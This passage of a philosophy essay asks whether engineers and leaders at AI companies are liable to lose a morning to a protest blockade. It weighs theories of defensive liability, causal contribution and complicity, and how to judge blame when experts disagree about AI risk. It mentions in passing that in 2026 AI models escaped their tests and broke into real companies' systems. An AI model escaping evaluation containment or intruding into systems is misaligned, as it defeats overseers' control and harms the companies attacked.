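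The last result is odd, because this engineer knows best what she is imposing on other people. David Clark makes a similar objection, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and also argues that mistakes about danger can make people liable. Suppose a demolition worker is about to blow up a building that he has good reason to believe is empty, but a family is inside. He has no false beliefs about the family's rights, yet it would be hard for him to complain if someone knocked the detonator out of his hand. The engineer who misjudges the danger is in much the same position. Christie, in *Mortal Mistakes*, objects to another part of the theory, arguing that Quong has no good grounds for treating culpability as irrelevant.

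### When the cost is a lost morning

Nearly all of these arguments are about killing, and there are good reasons to apply a looser standard to a blockade. Lazar objected that taking a small, reasonable risk is too slight a reason for someone to lose the right to life. A person's claim to enter their office on a particular morning is much weaker, so a slight reason may be enough for them to lose it.

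Suppose the engineer bears 1% of the responsibility for the death of someone who would otherwise have lived another 40 years. Under Bazargan's formula, the limit on the engineer's liability would be 1% of those 40 years, or about 146 days. Time is a crude measure of the harm of death, but losing a morning is clearly far below the limit.

A person who has done nothing may still have to bear some cost to avoid harming others. Thomson reports Frances Kamm's point that if the falling man, whom somebody pushed off a cliff, could steer himself away from you, he would have to do so even at considerable cost to himself, and at more cost than a passer-by would have to accept to save you. Kamm doubts that he would have to die for your sake, but it seems fair to expect him to accept a minor injury. If he owes that much, an engineer who chose her work can hardly owe less.

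Ferzan's standard is also easier to defend for violence than for delay. One possible reason to require blame for defensive harm but not for compensation is that defence usually injures the body, while compensation usually costs money. Bazargan rejects this reasoning because paying compensation could leave someone unable to pay for her own surgery. But if the reasoning is sound, it helps the protesters, because losing a morning is more like losing money than being injured. Someone could agree with Ferzan about killing and still think that blameless people are liable to a delay.

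It may help to treat liability as a matter of degree. Oliver (2018), in *Liability and Culpability*, proposes that a liability is a reason to give less weight to a person's interests, rather than the loss of a right. A slight liability could then justify a delay without coming close to justifying an injury. But Oliver bases liability mainly on culpable choices, so the engineer would not obviously be liable.

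The main opposing argument is that a blockade can be permissible because it imposes only a small loss, even if no one is liable to bear that loss. If protesters may take the engineer's morning because it matters so little compared with a life, they are imposing a lesser evil. She keeps her right to that morning, and they owe her something for losing it. This is correct, so the protesters cannot establish her liability just by pointing out how little she loses. They need McMahan's argument from fairness, that people who choose to create a danger should bear the burden of averting it before people who did not. Her small loss then answers the objection that she is losing too much for a reasonable choice.

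A loose standard could also make far too many people liable. Anyone who goes out in public might unknowingly carry flu and pass it to someone it would kill. Situations in which you must kill a blameless person to survive are extremely rare, but opportunities to delay people for a morning are common. If strangers could delay anyone whose reasonable behaviour might turn out badly, ordinary life would become very difficult. So even when the burden is small, it makes sense for liability to require a serious unjust threat and a danger that the person could have foreseen.

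What the lost morning achieves also matters. Thomson thinks that fault is irrelevant when an attacker will otherwise take your life, but she allows that it may matter when less is at stake. Perhaps you may kill an attacker who will otherwise take only your left foot if he is at fault, but not if he is blameless. It is fairer to compare the lost morning with the reduction in danger from one blockade than with human extinction, which is the comparison protesters tend to make. That reduction may be tiny, and if it is, the engineer's innocence might matter more than protesters suppose.

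On balance, there is a good case that a person need not be blameworthy to be liable to lose a single morning. The table compares what each theory implies, assuming the threat is real and stopping the person would avert it.

| Theory | What makes a person liable | Conscientious driver | Falling person | Careful but mistaken engineer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson | Being about to violate a right | Liable | Liable | Liable |
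| Otsuka and McMahan | Responsibility for an unjust threat | Liable, even to lethal force | Not liable | Liable |
| Bazargan | Responsibility, with a ceiling that rises with it | Liable, but not to lethal force | Not liable | Liable up to the ceiling |
| Ferzan | Culpability | Not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Quong | Treating people as if they lacked rights that they have | Not liable | Not liable | Depends on her mistake |
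| Tadros | Responsibility or culpability, among other grounds | Probably liable to some cost | Liable to some cost | Probably liable to some cost |

For a blockade, the disagreements that matter are whether liability requires blame, as Ferzan thinks, and whether a reasonable mistake about danger is enough to make someone liable, which Quong denies. Either Ferzan's or Quong's view could leave the careful engineer with a full right to enter the building, but would do little to protect a colleague who knew that the work was unjustifiably dangerous and carried on. The dispute about the falling person hardly matters here, because people choose to work for AI companies. Whether Bazargan is right about the ceiling doesn't matter much either, since a lost morning is well below it.

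## Tracing what each person contributes

Most theories of liability apply only to people who help cause a threat, so protesters need to explain what the people inside an AI company add to the danger. Hundreds of people may work on a single frontier model, and none of them could build it alone. Philosophers of war face a similar problem with civilians. A tank that unjustly threatens a village depends on its crew, but also on the factory that built it, the farmers who fed the crew and the taxpayers who paid for it all.

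### Civilians in an unjust war

The traditional rule against attacking civilians does not protect munitions workers, according to *Proportionality in the Morality of War*. Frowe and Renzo's *Introduction* to a symposium on war and causation describes how some philosophers defend a similar view by distinguishing military contributions, such as weapons, from food and medical supplies.

Fabre (2009), in *Guns, Food, and Liability to Attack in War*, rejects that separation because an army needs both food and guns to fight. She asks instead whether each person's contribution is significant enough on its own. Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, quote some of her examples: tightening screws on tank engines is not significant enough, but driving a truckload of munitions to the troops might be.

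In *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, McMahan (2011) argues that most soldiers on the unjust side are liable to attack and most civilians are not. A civilian's vote almost never changes an election, and only a small part of a civilian's taxes goes to the war, while the rest pays for things worth having. Even soldiers who never fire a shot go armed into a war zone, ready to kill if they have to, and so raise the risk to innocent people far more than voters do. McMahan compares civilians to ordinary drivers in his neighbourhood, and soldiers to a driver who intends to run him over if he finds him.

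Lazar (2010), in *The Responsibility Dilemma for Killing in War*, doubts that the difference is so large. An aircraft carrier may have a crew of more than 5,500 but only 60 to 80 aircraft, so most of the people on board never attack anyone. If their small contributions make them liable, the teacher who taught a gunner mathematics might be liable too. If small contributions do not count, many soldiers are no more liable than the civilians. McMahan replies that the planes could not fly without the support crew. That is true of the crew as a whole, but the planes might still fly without any one sailor.

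Frowe accepts that civilians who intentionally contribute to an unjust war can be liable to attack. As Beebee and Kaiserman describe her view, these civilians are protected mainly because they are hard to identify and hard to attack without killing innocent people nearby.

The arguments so far concern killing, but McMahan (2024), in *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War*, considers economic sanctions, which are much closer to a blockade. He argues that most Russian civilians bear some very small responsibility for their country's war, since enough of them acting together could have stopped it, though none could have done so alone. That responsibility may make them liable to suffer the minor hardships that sanctions cause, if the sanctions are likely enough to work, but not liable to be killed. He adds that sanctions also hurt Russians who openly opposed the war, which compounds the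 injustice they have already suffered. Staff who have fought for more caution inside an AI company could make a similar complaint about a blockade of their office.

If a Russian voter can be liable to minor hardship, an engineer who spends every working day on a dangerous model can surely be liable to lose a morning to a protest. But the same argument might cover a customer who pays for a chatbot, so protesters who single out the staff still need to explain why the staff's contribution matters more.

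### Whether contributions come in degrees

Anyone who calls a contribution "too small" assumes there is some way to measure it. Beebee and Kaiserman suspect that many philosophers use "causal contribution" to mean whatever gives the verdict they already wanted. They propose a measure but take no position on whether the size of a contribution affects liability.

On their theory, several events together cause an effect if they are jointly enough to bring it about and none of them is superfluous. Suppose a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm together cause a crash. In the circumstances, the probability of a crash was 90% given the drunkenness and 20% given the rain. The drunkenness then contributed 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.2), or about 82%, and the rain about 18%. In general:

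Contribution of one cause = probability of the effect given that cause ÷ the sum of such probabilities for all the causes

The distance between an action and its result does not matter on this measure. Someone who lights a very slow fuse makes a large contribution to a death that follows days later. If the fuse fizzles out but lightning strikes the bomb seconds later, the person who lit the fuse makes only a small contribution. So an engineer cannot shrink her share by pointing out that managers decided to release the model months after she finished her work. She would have to show that its release had been unlikely.

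Whether someone else would have done the work matters much more. Beebee and Kaiserman agree with Fabre that a worker who tightens a screw on a tank usually contributes very little, because someone else would have done it. But if only a rare specialist could have tightened the screw, the tank was useless without it, and he noticed by chance that it was loose, his contribution may be large.

The same can happen in an AI company. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the probability of a dangerous model is 5% given an engineer's work and 95% given the work of the rest of her team. Her share is 5%. If she has a skill that the team could not easily replace, so that the probability given the team's work is only 15%, her share rises to 25% for the same work, which makes job titles a poor guide to contribution.

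On this measure, an engineer's share falls when her colleagues become more reliable, and it seems strange that their reliability would make her less responsible. Her share also depends on whether we count her 200 colleagues as one cause or as 200. Beebee and Kaiserman admit that such shares would be hard to calculate in a real war, and they would be no easier to calculate in an AI company.

Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, argues that causes do not contribute to different degrees. She imagines a dish made mostly of beans, which could be of any kind, and flavoured with a little cilantro, which no other herb can replace. The beans come closer to being sufficient for the dish and the cilantro to being necessary, so she sees no principled way to say which contributes more. She concludes that anyone who wants to distinguish soldiers from civilians must do it on grounds other than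 how much they contribute.

Beebee and Kaiserman reply that there may be two kinds of contribution, so some comparisons have no answer. This seems right, since one person can be taller and another heavier with no fact about who is bigger, even though height and weight both come in degrees. But Sartorio's example fits AI companies well. Ordinary engineers may write most of the code for a model while one specialist fixes a fault that nobody else could, and it may be pointless to argue about who did more.

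Victor Tadros accepts that contributing to a threat affects what a person is liable to, but according to Beebee and Kaiserman, he denies that contributing more makes a person liable to more. In a draft of *Causation, Culpability and Liability*, Tadros imagines that Veronica and Wilma each write to a hit man, telling him to kill Dan, but only Veronica's letter arrives. Tadros holds that causing the threat matters independently of blame, so he distinguishes Veronica from Wilma even though both meant to have Dan killed. He also argues that Dan may force Irene, an innocent bystander, to accept a small harm to save him, because she has a duty to rescue him when the harm to her is that small. If he is right, someone who contributes nothing to a threat may still have to bear a small harm to save a life. This argument supports protesters only if a single blockade does enough good to give bystanders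 such a duty.

Christie argues in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm* that a person need not cause a threat to be liable. In Christie's example, six riflemen are about to execute a prisoner unjustly. Only two of the rifles are loaded, and none of the men knows which. The prisoner has a hidden gun, and if he shoots any one of them, the others will flee. If liability requires causation, he may not shoot a man whose rifle is empty, even if that man is the only one he can hit. Christie finds this hard to accept because all six have behaved the same way.

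McMahan answers that people who impose risks are like gamblers, who cannot complain that only some of them lose. Christie objects that gamblers know the rules before they play. Nobody told the riflemen that a bullet would make them liable, and the philosophers disagree about whether it should.

Christie's argument would help protesters who cannot tell which of two equally reckless teams is building the dangerous model. It would be a weaker justification for imposing costs on a careful engineer, because the riflemen in Christie's example are all willing to take part in a murder. Christie also leaves open how to limit liability once causation is no longer required. An applicant whom OpenAI rejected may have wanted to do the same reckless work as the people it hired, but it would be odd if protesters could therefore block the door of his current employer.

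### The engineer whom the company can replace

Suppose an engineer quits an AI company at the start of the year. The company takes eight weeks to replace her, and the new engineer is 90% as productive. Over the year the company loses eight weeks of work and then a tenth of the remaining 44 weeks, which is 8 + 0.1 × 44 = 12.4 of the 52 weeks of work she would have done if she had stayed.

Anyone who equates a contribution with the difference it makes will use 12.4. McMahan seems to lean this way when he discounts votes because the election would have turned out the same. In *Contribution to Collective Harms and Responsibility*, Jubb measures each polluter's contribution by how much it pours into the river, which fits the larger figure.

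Beebee and Kaiserman would use neither number. On their theory, the engineer's share is smaller if she is easy to replace, but not by this formula. Sartorio would say only that her work is a cause, and Christie does not require it to be one. For Frowe, it matters that the engineer contributes intentionally.

There is a good reason to prefer 52 weeks when asking what the engineer is responsible for. If all the engineers in a company of 100 were equally replaceable, each would be credited with 12.4 weeks, and about three-quarters of the company's work would be attributed to nobody. Similarly, a hit man cannot excuse himself by saying that someone else would have taken the job. But 12.4 weeks is the better figure for an engineer who wants to know how much her leaving would slow the company.

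Neither figure measures what a blockade prevents. When an engineer is stuck outside for a morning, the company does not hire a replacement, and she may catch up on the work that evening.

### If another company would build it anyway

AI staff can make the same argument about their employer. If OpenAI stopped, perhaps a rival would soon build a similar system, so the danger would hardly change.

Beebee and Kaiserman discuss a cabinet that votes for an unjust war. If the motion would have passed without any one minister's vote, no single vote made a difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that no minister helped to cause the war. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined, meaning that there was more than enough to bring it about. Beebee and Kaiserman add that a minister whose vote influences the others contributes more than they do. The same may be true of a leading AI company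 if its new models lead its rivals to move faster.

Jubb makes a similar point about factories that together pour four times as much effluent into a lake as it takes to kill the fish. Each factory still owes a share of the costs in proportion to what it poured. Having rivals therefore gives AI staff a reason to doubt that protesters will achieve much, but it does not show that the staff contribute nothing.

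A better version of the argument is that a careful company makes the world safer by building its system before a careless one does. Suppose the careless company's system would carry a 2% risk of catastrophe and the careful company's only 1%. If the careful company's success keeps its rival out, it halves the risk. But if both go ahead and the risks are independent, the careful company has raised the total risk from 2% to almost 3%. So the defence works only if careful companies displace careless ones.

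### What people do together

McMahan points out that when more people contribute to a threat, each may contribute less, and stopping any one of them does less good. In one of his examples, which Lazar discusses, a rescuer can free an unjustly held prisoner only by killing the guards, who are minimally responsible. McMahan thinks killing them can be disproportionate if there are enough of them. Lazar objects that the members of a gang could then escape liability by recruiting more members. He would weigh killing each guard against the whole harm that this is necessary to prevent, rather than against that guard's fraction of it. Likewise, an AI company should not be able to free its staff from liability by hiring more people.

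One way to avoid this result is to hold people responsible for what they do together. The lookout at a bank robbery takes no money, but he is a party to the robbery, and it would be strange to ask what percentage of it he caused. Jubb lists several grounds for this shared responsibility, or complicity, including taking part in a group's action, authorising it and choosing to join the group. On such a view, the engineer is responsible for the model her team builds, whether she did 12.4 weeks of the work or 52.

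McMahan warns against holding people liable by association, as terrorists do when they target people for their nationality. Complicity avoids this problem if it requires taking part in a shared plan, not just working for the company. An engineer who trains a model takes part because she coordinates with her colleagues to produce it, while a cleaner who works in the same room every night may not. Many other staff, such as recruiters and lawyers, fall somewhere in between.

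Whether someone is complicit also depends on which plan is in question. Someone who adapts an old model for translating documents may have no part in training the dangerous new one, even if both projects serve the company's mission. Complicity doesn't make everyone equally liable, since a lookout probably owes less than the person who planned the robbery.

Complicity is especially useful for judging research, because many experiments fail. If two researchers try different ways to make a model more capable and only one succeeds, it seems arbitrary to hold only the successful one responsible. Christie suggests that dropping the causal requirement may help explain why members of a group with equal roles and equal blame can be equally liable, even if only some contribute.

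### Safety researchers

Safety researchers' contributions are harder to trace because their work may reduce the danger and also help the company advance. Suppose a company's models carry a 1% risk of catastrophe, and a researcher cuts this by a tenth, to 0.9%. Her success also makes the models easier to sell, so the company uses them more widely and builds the next ones sooner. If that raises the remaining risk by 5%, the total is 0.945%, and she has done some good. If it raises the remaining risk by 15%, the total is 1.035%, and the world would have been safer without her. Nobody can measure either effect this precisely, so reasonable people can disagree about whether she reduced the risk or increased it.

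People considering these jobs hear conflicting advice. Some advise taking them because researchers inside a company can study its most capable models before outsiders can, and other companies may adopt the methods they discover. If careful people refuse the jobs, careless people may also fill them instead. Others advise against taking them because a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. A respected safety team can also reassure regulators and attract talented recruits who would otherwise have hesitated, and a researcher who depends on the company for her income may become slower to criticise it.

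If someone 90% as good would otherwise do the researcher's job, she does less good by taking it, as well as less harm. So she can't count all 52 weeks of her safety work as a benefit if she counts only 12.4 weeks of her help to the company as a harm.

A person's duties probably matter more than their job title. Someone who tests models for dangerous abilities and can delay a release is more likely to reduce the risk than someone who mainly makes a chatbot more pleasant to use. Similarly, Lazar mentions the US Army's military lawyers, whom an enemy would count as soldiers although part of their job is to restrain other soldiers.

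If a safety researcher reduces the danger on balance, there is no defensive reason to stop her work, because keeping her out for a morning would slightly increase the danger. McMahan's exemption for justified conduct, which he also applies to paying taxes, might protect her too. But she could still be complicit. A mechanic who repairs the brakes on a getaway car makes the streets safer for pedestrians, but he is still helping with the robbery. The researcher is in a similar position if the company could not release a dangerous model without her approval and she gives it.

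### Contributions that were cheap to avoid

Jubb proposes a limit that would protect many people with peripheral roles in a company. He addresses who should pay for harms that many people cause, not self-defence, so using his proposal to judge a blockade extends it.

Jubb starts from the idea that people should have as much control over their liabilities as is compatible with the same control for others. When a new supermarket puts local shopkeepers out of business, every customer who switched has contributed to the shopkeepers losing their businesses. But it would be absurd to make people trace the effects of each week's shopping, and a public safety net can help the shopkeepers with less burden on everyone. Factory owners who poison a river are different because they can choose how to dispose of their waste. Jubb concludes that contributing to a harm should make people liable only if they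 could have avoided it fairly easily, paying would not ruin them, and the liability would not deter people from too many worthwhile activities. Doctors who had to pay the full cost of every mistake, for example, might refuse to perform risky operations that their patients need.

An experienced AI engineer with several other job offers would usually meet the first two conditions, since she could work elsewhere and losing a morning would do her little harm. The third is less certain because a broad rule might also discourage people from developing vaccines, but limiting liability to serious unjust threats would largely avoid that.

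Jubb thinks that contribution is the wrong basis for liability when a group coordinates its actions, because its members depend on one another too much for anyone to divide the harm between them. An AI company is such a group, so his method of dividing costs by the amount of effluent does not carry over to its staff. But his reason for caring about control still applies. Two engineers may write the same amount of code for the same model, but one might be able to leave for another job next week while the other would lose her right to stay in the country if she quit. The second has a much stronger complaint when protesters lock the door.

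## Judging blame when informed people disagree about the danger

Two engineers can write the same amount of code for the same dangerous model and not be equally to blame for it. Suppose four people on one team do equal work, and that work poses a real and unjust threat.

- The sceptic has read the main arguments, questioned the colleagues who worry, and concluded that a catastrophe is very unlikely.
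- The incurious engineer has never looked into it.
- The reformer thinks a catastrophe is fairly likely, but believes that she lowers the risk by staying.
- The mercenary also thinks it is fairly likely, doesn't believe that he is lowering the risk, and stays for the money.

Some theories allow people to be liable without being blameworthy. But Ferzan's does not, and Tadros would want protesters to obstruct the mercenary rather than the sceptic if they could choose between them.

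Blame is easiest to judge for the mercenary, who believes that his work endangers strangers without justification and does it anyway. Disagreement among informed people about the danger doesn't excuse him, because he agrees with those who are worried. He might have a partial excuse if he needed the salary for a child's medical treatment, but not if he wanted it for a bigger house.

His three colleagues each have a mistaken belief, or a gap in their knowledge, that might excuse them.

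### When ignorance is an excuse

A nurse who injects a patient from a mislabelled vial is not to blame if the factory made the error. If the label was correct and she didn't bother to read it, she is. Michael Zimmerman, in *Moral Responsibility and Ignorance* (1997), and Gideon Rosen, in *Culpability and Ignorance* (2003), turn this thought into a general theory:

1. Someone who does wrong out of ignorance is to blame only if she is to blame for her ignorance.
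2. She is to blame for her ignorance only if it comes from an earlier fault, such as not reading the label.
3. She is to blame for the earlier fault only if she knew at the time that it was wrong, or if her ignorance of that came from a still earlier fault.

The chain has to end with someone knowingly doing wrong, or nobody is to blame. Rosen applies this to moral beliefs as well as factual ones. In his example, an ancient Hittite lord buys and sells people without ever suspecting that slavery is wrong. If no earlier fault explains the lord's belief, Rosen thinks we should not blame him.

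Elizabeth Harman disagrees in *Does Moral Ignorance Exculpate?* (2011). She accepts that ignorance of the facts can excuse someone, but the slaveholder knows what he is doing to his slaves. If he sees nothing wrong with it, she argues, that is because he does not care enough about them, and he is to blame for that.

The sceptic is mistaken about the facts, so Rosen and Harman would both excuse her if she inquired honestly. Another engineer might accept that the risk of extinction is 5% but think that companies may impose it on everyone because the law allows them to. Rosen might excuse this moral mistake, but Harman would not.

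Harman is more convincing than Rosen about slavery, but AI raises harder moral questions. Bostrom has argued that even a high risk of catastrophe may be worth taking for people who will otherwise die of old age. An engineer who accepts his argument may be wrong about what she is entitled to impose on others, but it would be odd to say that she doesn't care whether they live. The engineer who relies on the law has less of an excuse, since it takes little thought to see that a lawful act can wrong somebody.

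Rosen and Zimmerman hold that the incurious engineer is to blame only if he realised at some point that he ought to find out more. He very likely did. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning of a real risk that AI will develop faster than people can understand or control it. If a colleague asked him to sign and he deleted the message because the subject made him uncomfortable, he knowingly avoided the question.

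He would then resemble the shipowner in W. K. Clifford's *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), who suspects his old ship is unsafe, talks himself out of his doubts and sends it to sea full of emigrants. The shipowner sincerely believes they will arrive safely, but Clifford holds him guilty of their deaths because he had no right to believe that on the evidence he had. Clifford adds that he would have been just as guilty if the ship had survived.

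The incurious engineer is to blame for failing to inquire, but that is not as bad as knowingly endangering people for money. What he would have found also matters. If an honest inquiry would have left him as confident as the sceptic, his failure was careless but made no difference to what he built.

### What researchers believe

The sceptic's excuse depends on how good her inquiry was. One thing she should have looked at is what other informed people think.

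The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. According to its *FAQ*, it invited about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, without mentioning risk in the invitation, and about 15% took part. One question asked for the probability of AI progress "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), so some must have given much higher figures. Researchers who had thought little about the subject also gave a median of 5%, which suggests that the result is not due to worried people being more likely to reply.

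Some researchers object to how surveys ask about AI risk. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in one because he thought many of the questions took the perspective of people who expect an AI catastrophe (Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) also criticise the framing in *What are AI researchers worried about?* In mid-2024 they asked 4,260 researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers were about existential risk, and 87% of the researchers thought AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks.

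Only about 4% of the people O'Donovan's team invited gave usable answers, so the sample may be less representative than the earlier one. The two results are also compatible, because someone can think there is a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening.

Both surveys came before the break-ins of 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. They judged that 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. A financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of extinction.

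An engineer who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% is more optimistic than the typical researcher in the 2023 survey, but not a crank. If she thinks no serious researcher worries about extinction, she is badly informed. Even at 0.1%, she needs a reason to think the work is worth the risk.

### Expertise, openness and money

Counting experts does not settle who is right. AI Impacts treats the researchers' answers as rough guesses, and knowing how to train a model does not make someone good at predicting what later models will do in ten years. The sceptic should have considered the arguments of people who study how models behave in tests, particularly if she works on something else, such as making chips run faster.

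Her openness to correction is easier to check. Suppose she said in 2025 that she would start to worry if models escaped their tests and broke into real companies' systems, which they did in the summer of 2026. Her earlier confidence was probably honest if she then took the danger more seriously, and probably not if she immediately found a reason why break-ins don't count.

Salary and shares give staff a reason to reach a convenient conclusion about the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that Anthropic might be worth almost $2 trillion when it went public. Employees who own shares could lose money if the company slows down.

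But money does not seem to stop people from believing in the danger. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are", and senior employees usually have the most shares. Money may instead affect what people do about the danger. Someone who wants to keep a lucrative job can believe that AI is very dangerous and that her own work makes it less so. The pull of money is therefore at least as much a problem for the reformer as for the sceptic.

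### Why Carlsmith joined Anthropic and Coxon left

Before starting work at Anthropic in November 2025, Joe Carlsmith, who has written about AI risk for years, published his reasons for joining. His job was to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He thinks the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic might play an important role in that. He does not think the benefits currently justify building superintelligence, or that any private company should be in a position to impose such a risk on everyone. The only viable justification he sees for trying to build it is that someone else may do so otherwise.

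He still thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like to be. A leading company can share credible evidence of danger, set an example in how it tests its models, and support regulation, and he judges that these benefits outweigh the harm Anthropic does by adding to the race. Even if he is wrong about the company, he thinks his own work there could do good.

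Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Nolan, Coxon wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly". He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in how much was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were racing to build superintelligence first because they did not trust anyone else to be as careful. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* notes that he also thought private companies should not be making this decision alone.

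In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. He left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. Giving up the money is good evidence that he believed what he said, but it does not show that he was right.

Carlsmith and Coxon agree that the danger is serious and that companies should not be deciding alone whether to take the risk. They disagree mainly about whether a careful company can stay careful in a race. Coxon also had more reason than Carlsmith to think his work added to the danger, because he worked on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires much of its ability. Each may have been right about his own job.

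Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by agreeing with him about the danger, but he stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe.

Reformers like Hubinger and Carlsmith have not ignored the danger. If they are to blame for anything, it is for accepting too easily that the world is safer with them inside the company. It counts in their favour if their jobs do what their argument requires and if they have said what would make them leave. Carlsmith says that he will leave if he decides that joining was a mistake, and that he is trying to make sure he can afford to.

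He also admits that his salary and shares could distort his judgement. A commenter on *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, a copy of his essay posted on the forum LessWrong, asked why he was comfortable taking the shares, since he could lose huge sums if his own work suggested that a model was unsafe. The question is fair, and turning down the shares would have removed some of the doubt.

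A reformer who was this careful may be only slightly to blame if she turns out to be wrong. But she knowingly risked other people's lives based on her own estimate, so she should not be surprised if some of them object.

### Evil or negligent

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller proposed a much harsher judgement in the comments under an essay by Nate Soares, who had urged people to speak more courageously about the danger of AI. Miller wanted them to show moral courage too, by calling AI companies' leaders, funders and employees evil. He included safety staff, whose work he considered a performance for the public. He wrote that critics should stigmatise and ostracise all of them, and later offer redemption to those who blew the whistle on their employers.

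One reply came from an Anthropic employee who worked on making the company's models more capable and put the chance that doing so was a horrible mistake at about 25%. The employee thought most AI staff fall somewhere between people of ordinary character who tell themselves a vague story about doing good and principled people trying their best. The employee considered it unfair to call them evil, but reasonable to accuse them of "something like negligence / willful ignorance", and added that most people would make the same mistake in their position.

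Another commenter objected that most people are not in that position, because they have not sought work that gives them so much power over everyone else. This is a good objection. We expect a pilot to make more checks than a cyclist because a pilot's mistake can kill more people, and anyone who helps to build frontier AI has a similar duty to look into the danger.

Miller argued that AI staff cannot plead ignorance, because they are clever, most have heard the arguments about the danger, and their own chief executives acknowledge the risk. This is a strong reply to incurious engineers but a weak one to sceptics, who have heard the arguments and found them unconvincing.

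In law, negligence roughly means failing to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have dealt with, and recklessness means knowingly taking a risk without good reason. The incurious engineer is negligent. The mercenary is reckless, which is more serious, and an honest sceptic is neither. The reformer is reckless only if her reason for staying is bad and she knows it or has avoided finding out.

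Calling someone evil goes further because it condemns their whole character. One participant in the discussion called the work and a few prominent people in AI evil, but argued that not everyone who does evil things is evil. That is more sensible than condemning everyone in the industry. Justifying a blockade requires even less blame, since a blockade aims to interrupt the work, and people can be liable to an interruption without deserving to be outcasts.

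### Leaders who admit the danger

Chief executives have more evidence than most engineers and much more power to act on it, so carelessness is harder to excuse in them. But some have been open about the danger. Amodei has estimated it at 10% to 25%, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Altman calling superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

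In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport is appalled by the candour of Hubinger and Marks. In his view, they had announced that they were building a weapon of mass destruction and had no interest in stopping.

Whether a leader who admits the risk is more to blame than one who denies it depends on what the denier believes. Suppose three chief executives run equally dangerous companies. The first thinks there is a 15% chance of catastrophe and says so. The second thinks the same but tells everyone that the fear is science fiction. The third has studied the question honestly and believes that the risk is negligible.

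The liar is the most to blame, because he takes the same risk as the candid leader and also deceives people who might otherwise have protected themselves. The candid leader is more to blame than the honest denier, because he knows what he is risking. He is to blame for taking the risk, and his public statement is only evidence that he knew about it, so he would have been no less to blame if he had kept quiet. If protesters obstruct only the companies whose leaders speak openly, they give other leaders a reason to lie.

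However, being candid about the danger does not justify continuing the work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. Nolan reports that he also called racing towards self-improving AI risky, and favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules. Yet OpenAI had begun training a significantly more powerful model on 28 August 2026, less than two weeks earlier.

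A defender of OpenAI could say that it is consistent to want a rule for everybody and not follow it alone, just as people who vote for higher taxes don't have to send the government extra money in the meantime. This defence is weaker when lives are at stake, since someone who campaigns for a law against drunk driving should not drive drunk while waiting for it to pass. A leader who thinks the race is dangerous needs to show that people are safer if his company stays in it, and he should have to defend that claim as carefully as the reformer does.

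### When the protesters may be mistaken

Protesters also act on a disputed estimate, and they may be the unreasonable ones. The Next Web notes that many serious researchers put the risk of extinction far below Hubinger's figure, and some put it at effectively zero.

Newport shares the protesters' anger at the companies, but he doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves. He thinks the danger comes from a narrow class of agents that have hacking tools and few safety checks and run for days without supervision. In his view, companies could stop developing these agents and lose almost none of their projected revenue. If he is right, protesters have good reason to call the companies reckless, but Stop AI is wrong to demand that OpenAI shut down.

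Protesters should have to pass the same tests as the sceptic. They rarely own shares in AI companies, but they may have friends in the movement and a public reputation to protect, and may hear mostly from people who agree with them. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard, the median audience member put the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment at 40% to 60%, roughly ten times the researchers' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* partly attributes the gap to who chose to attend. A protester who mistakes such a crowd's opinion for expert opinion has been careless, and so has an engineer who asks only close colleagues.

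Because a blockade takes up only a morning of people's time, protesters may act on weaker evidence than they would need to justify injuring someone. But they still need some evidence. Otherwise, anyone could justify a blockade by imagining a large enough disaster, and people who believe phone masts will kill millions would be entitled to block a telephone company's door.

The protesters have much better evidence than that. They can point to the researchers' median of 5%, the estimates of people who work on the problem inside the companies, and the break-ins of 2026. This makes it reasonable to believe the risk is serious, but not that catastrophe is certain. Reasonable disagreement may still be a reason to leave enforcement to public authorities. The protesters would also be wrong to treat signing *Pacing the Frontier* as a confession of wrongdoing. Its 1,171 signatories asked the American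 government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing AI down, and did not say their own work was wrong.

Protesters who are right about the danger can still easily be wrong about a particular employee. Some employees doubt the danger, while others believe in it but stay for the money, and protesters outside the building can't tell them apart. A protester who accuses a doubter of selling her conscience makes a serious accusation without any evidence. Protesters similarly criticise the companies for taking a serious risk without evidence that it is justified.

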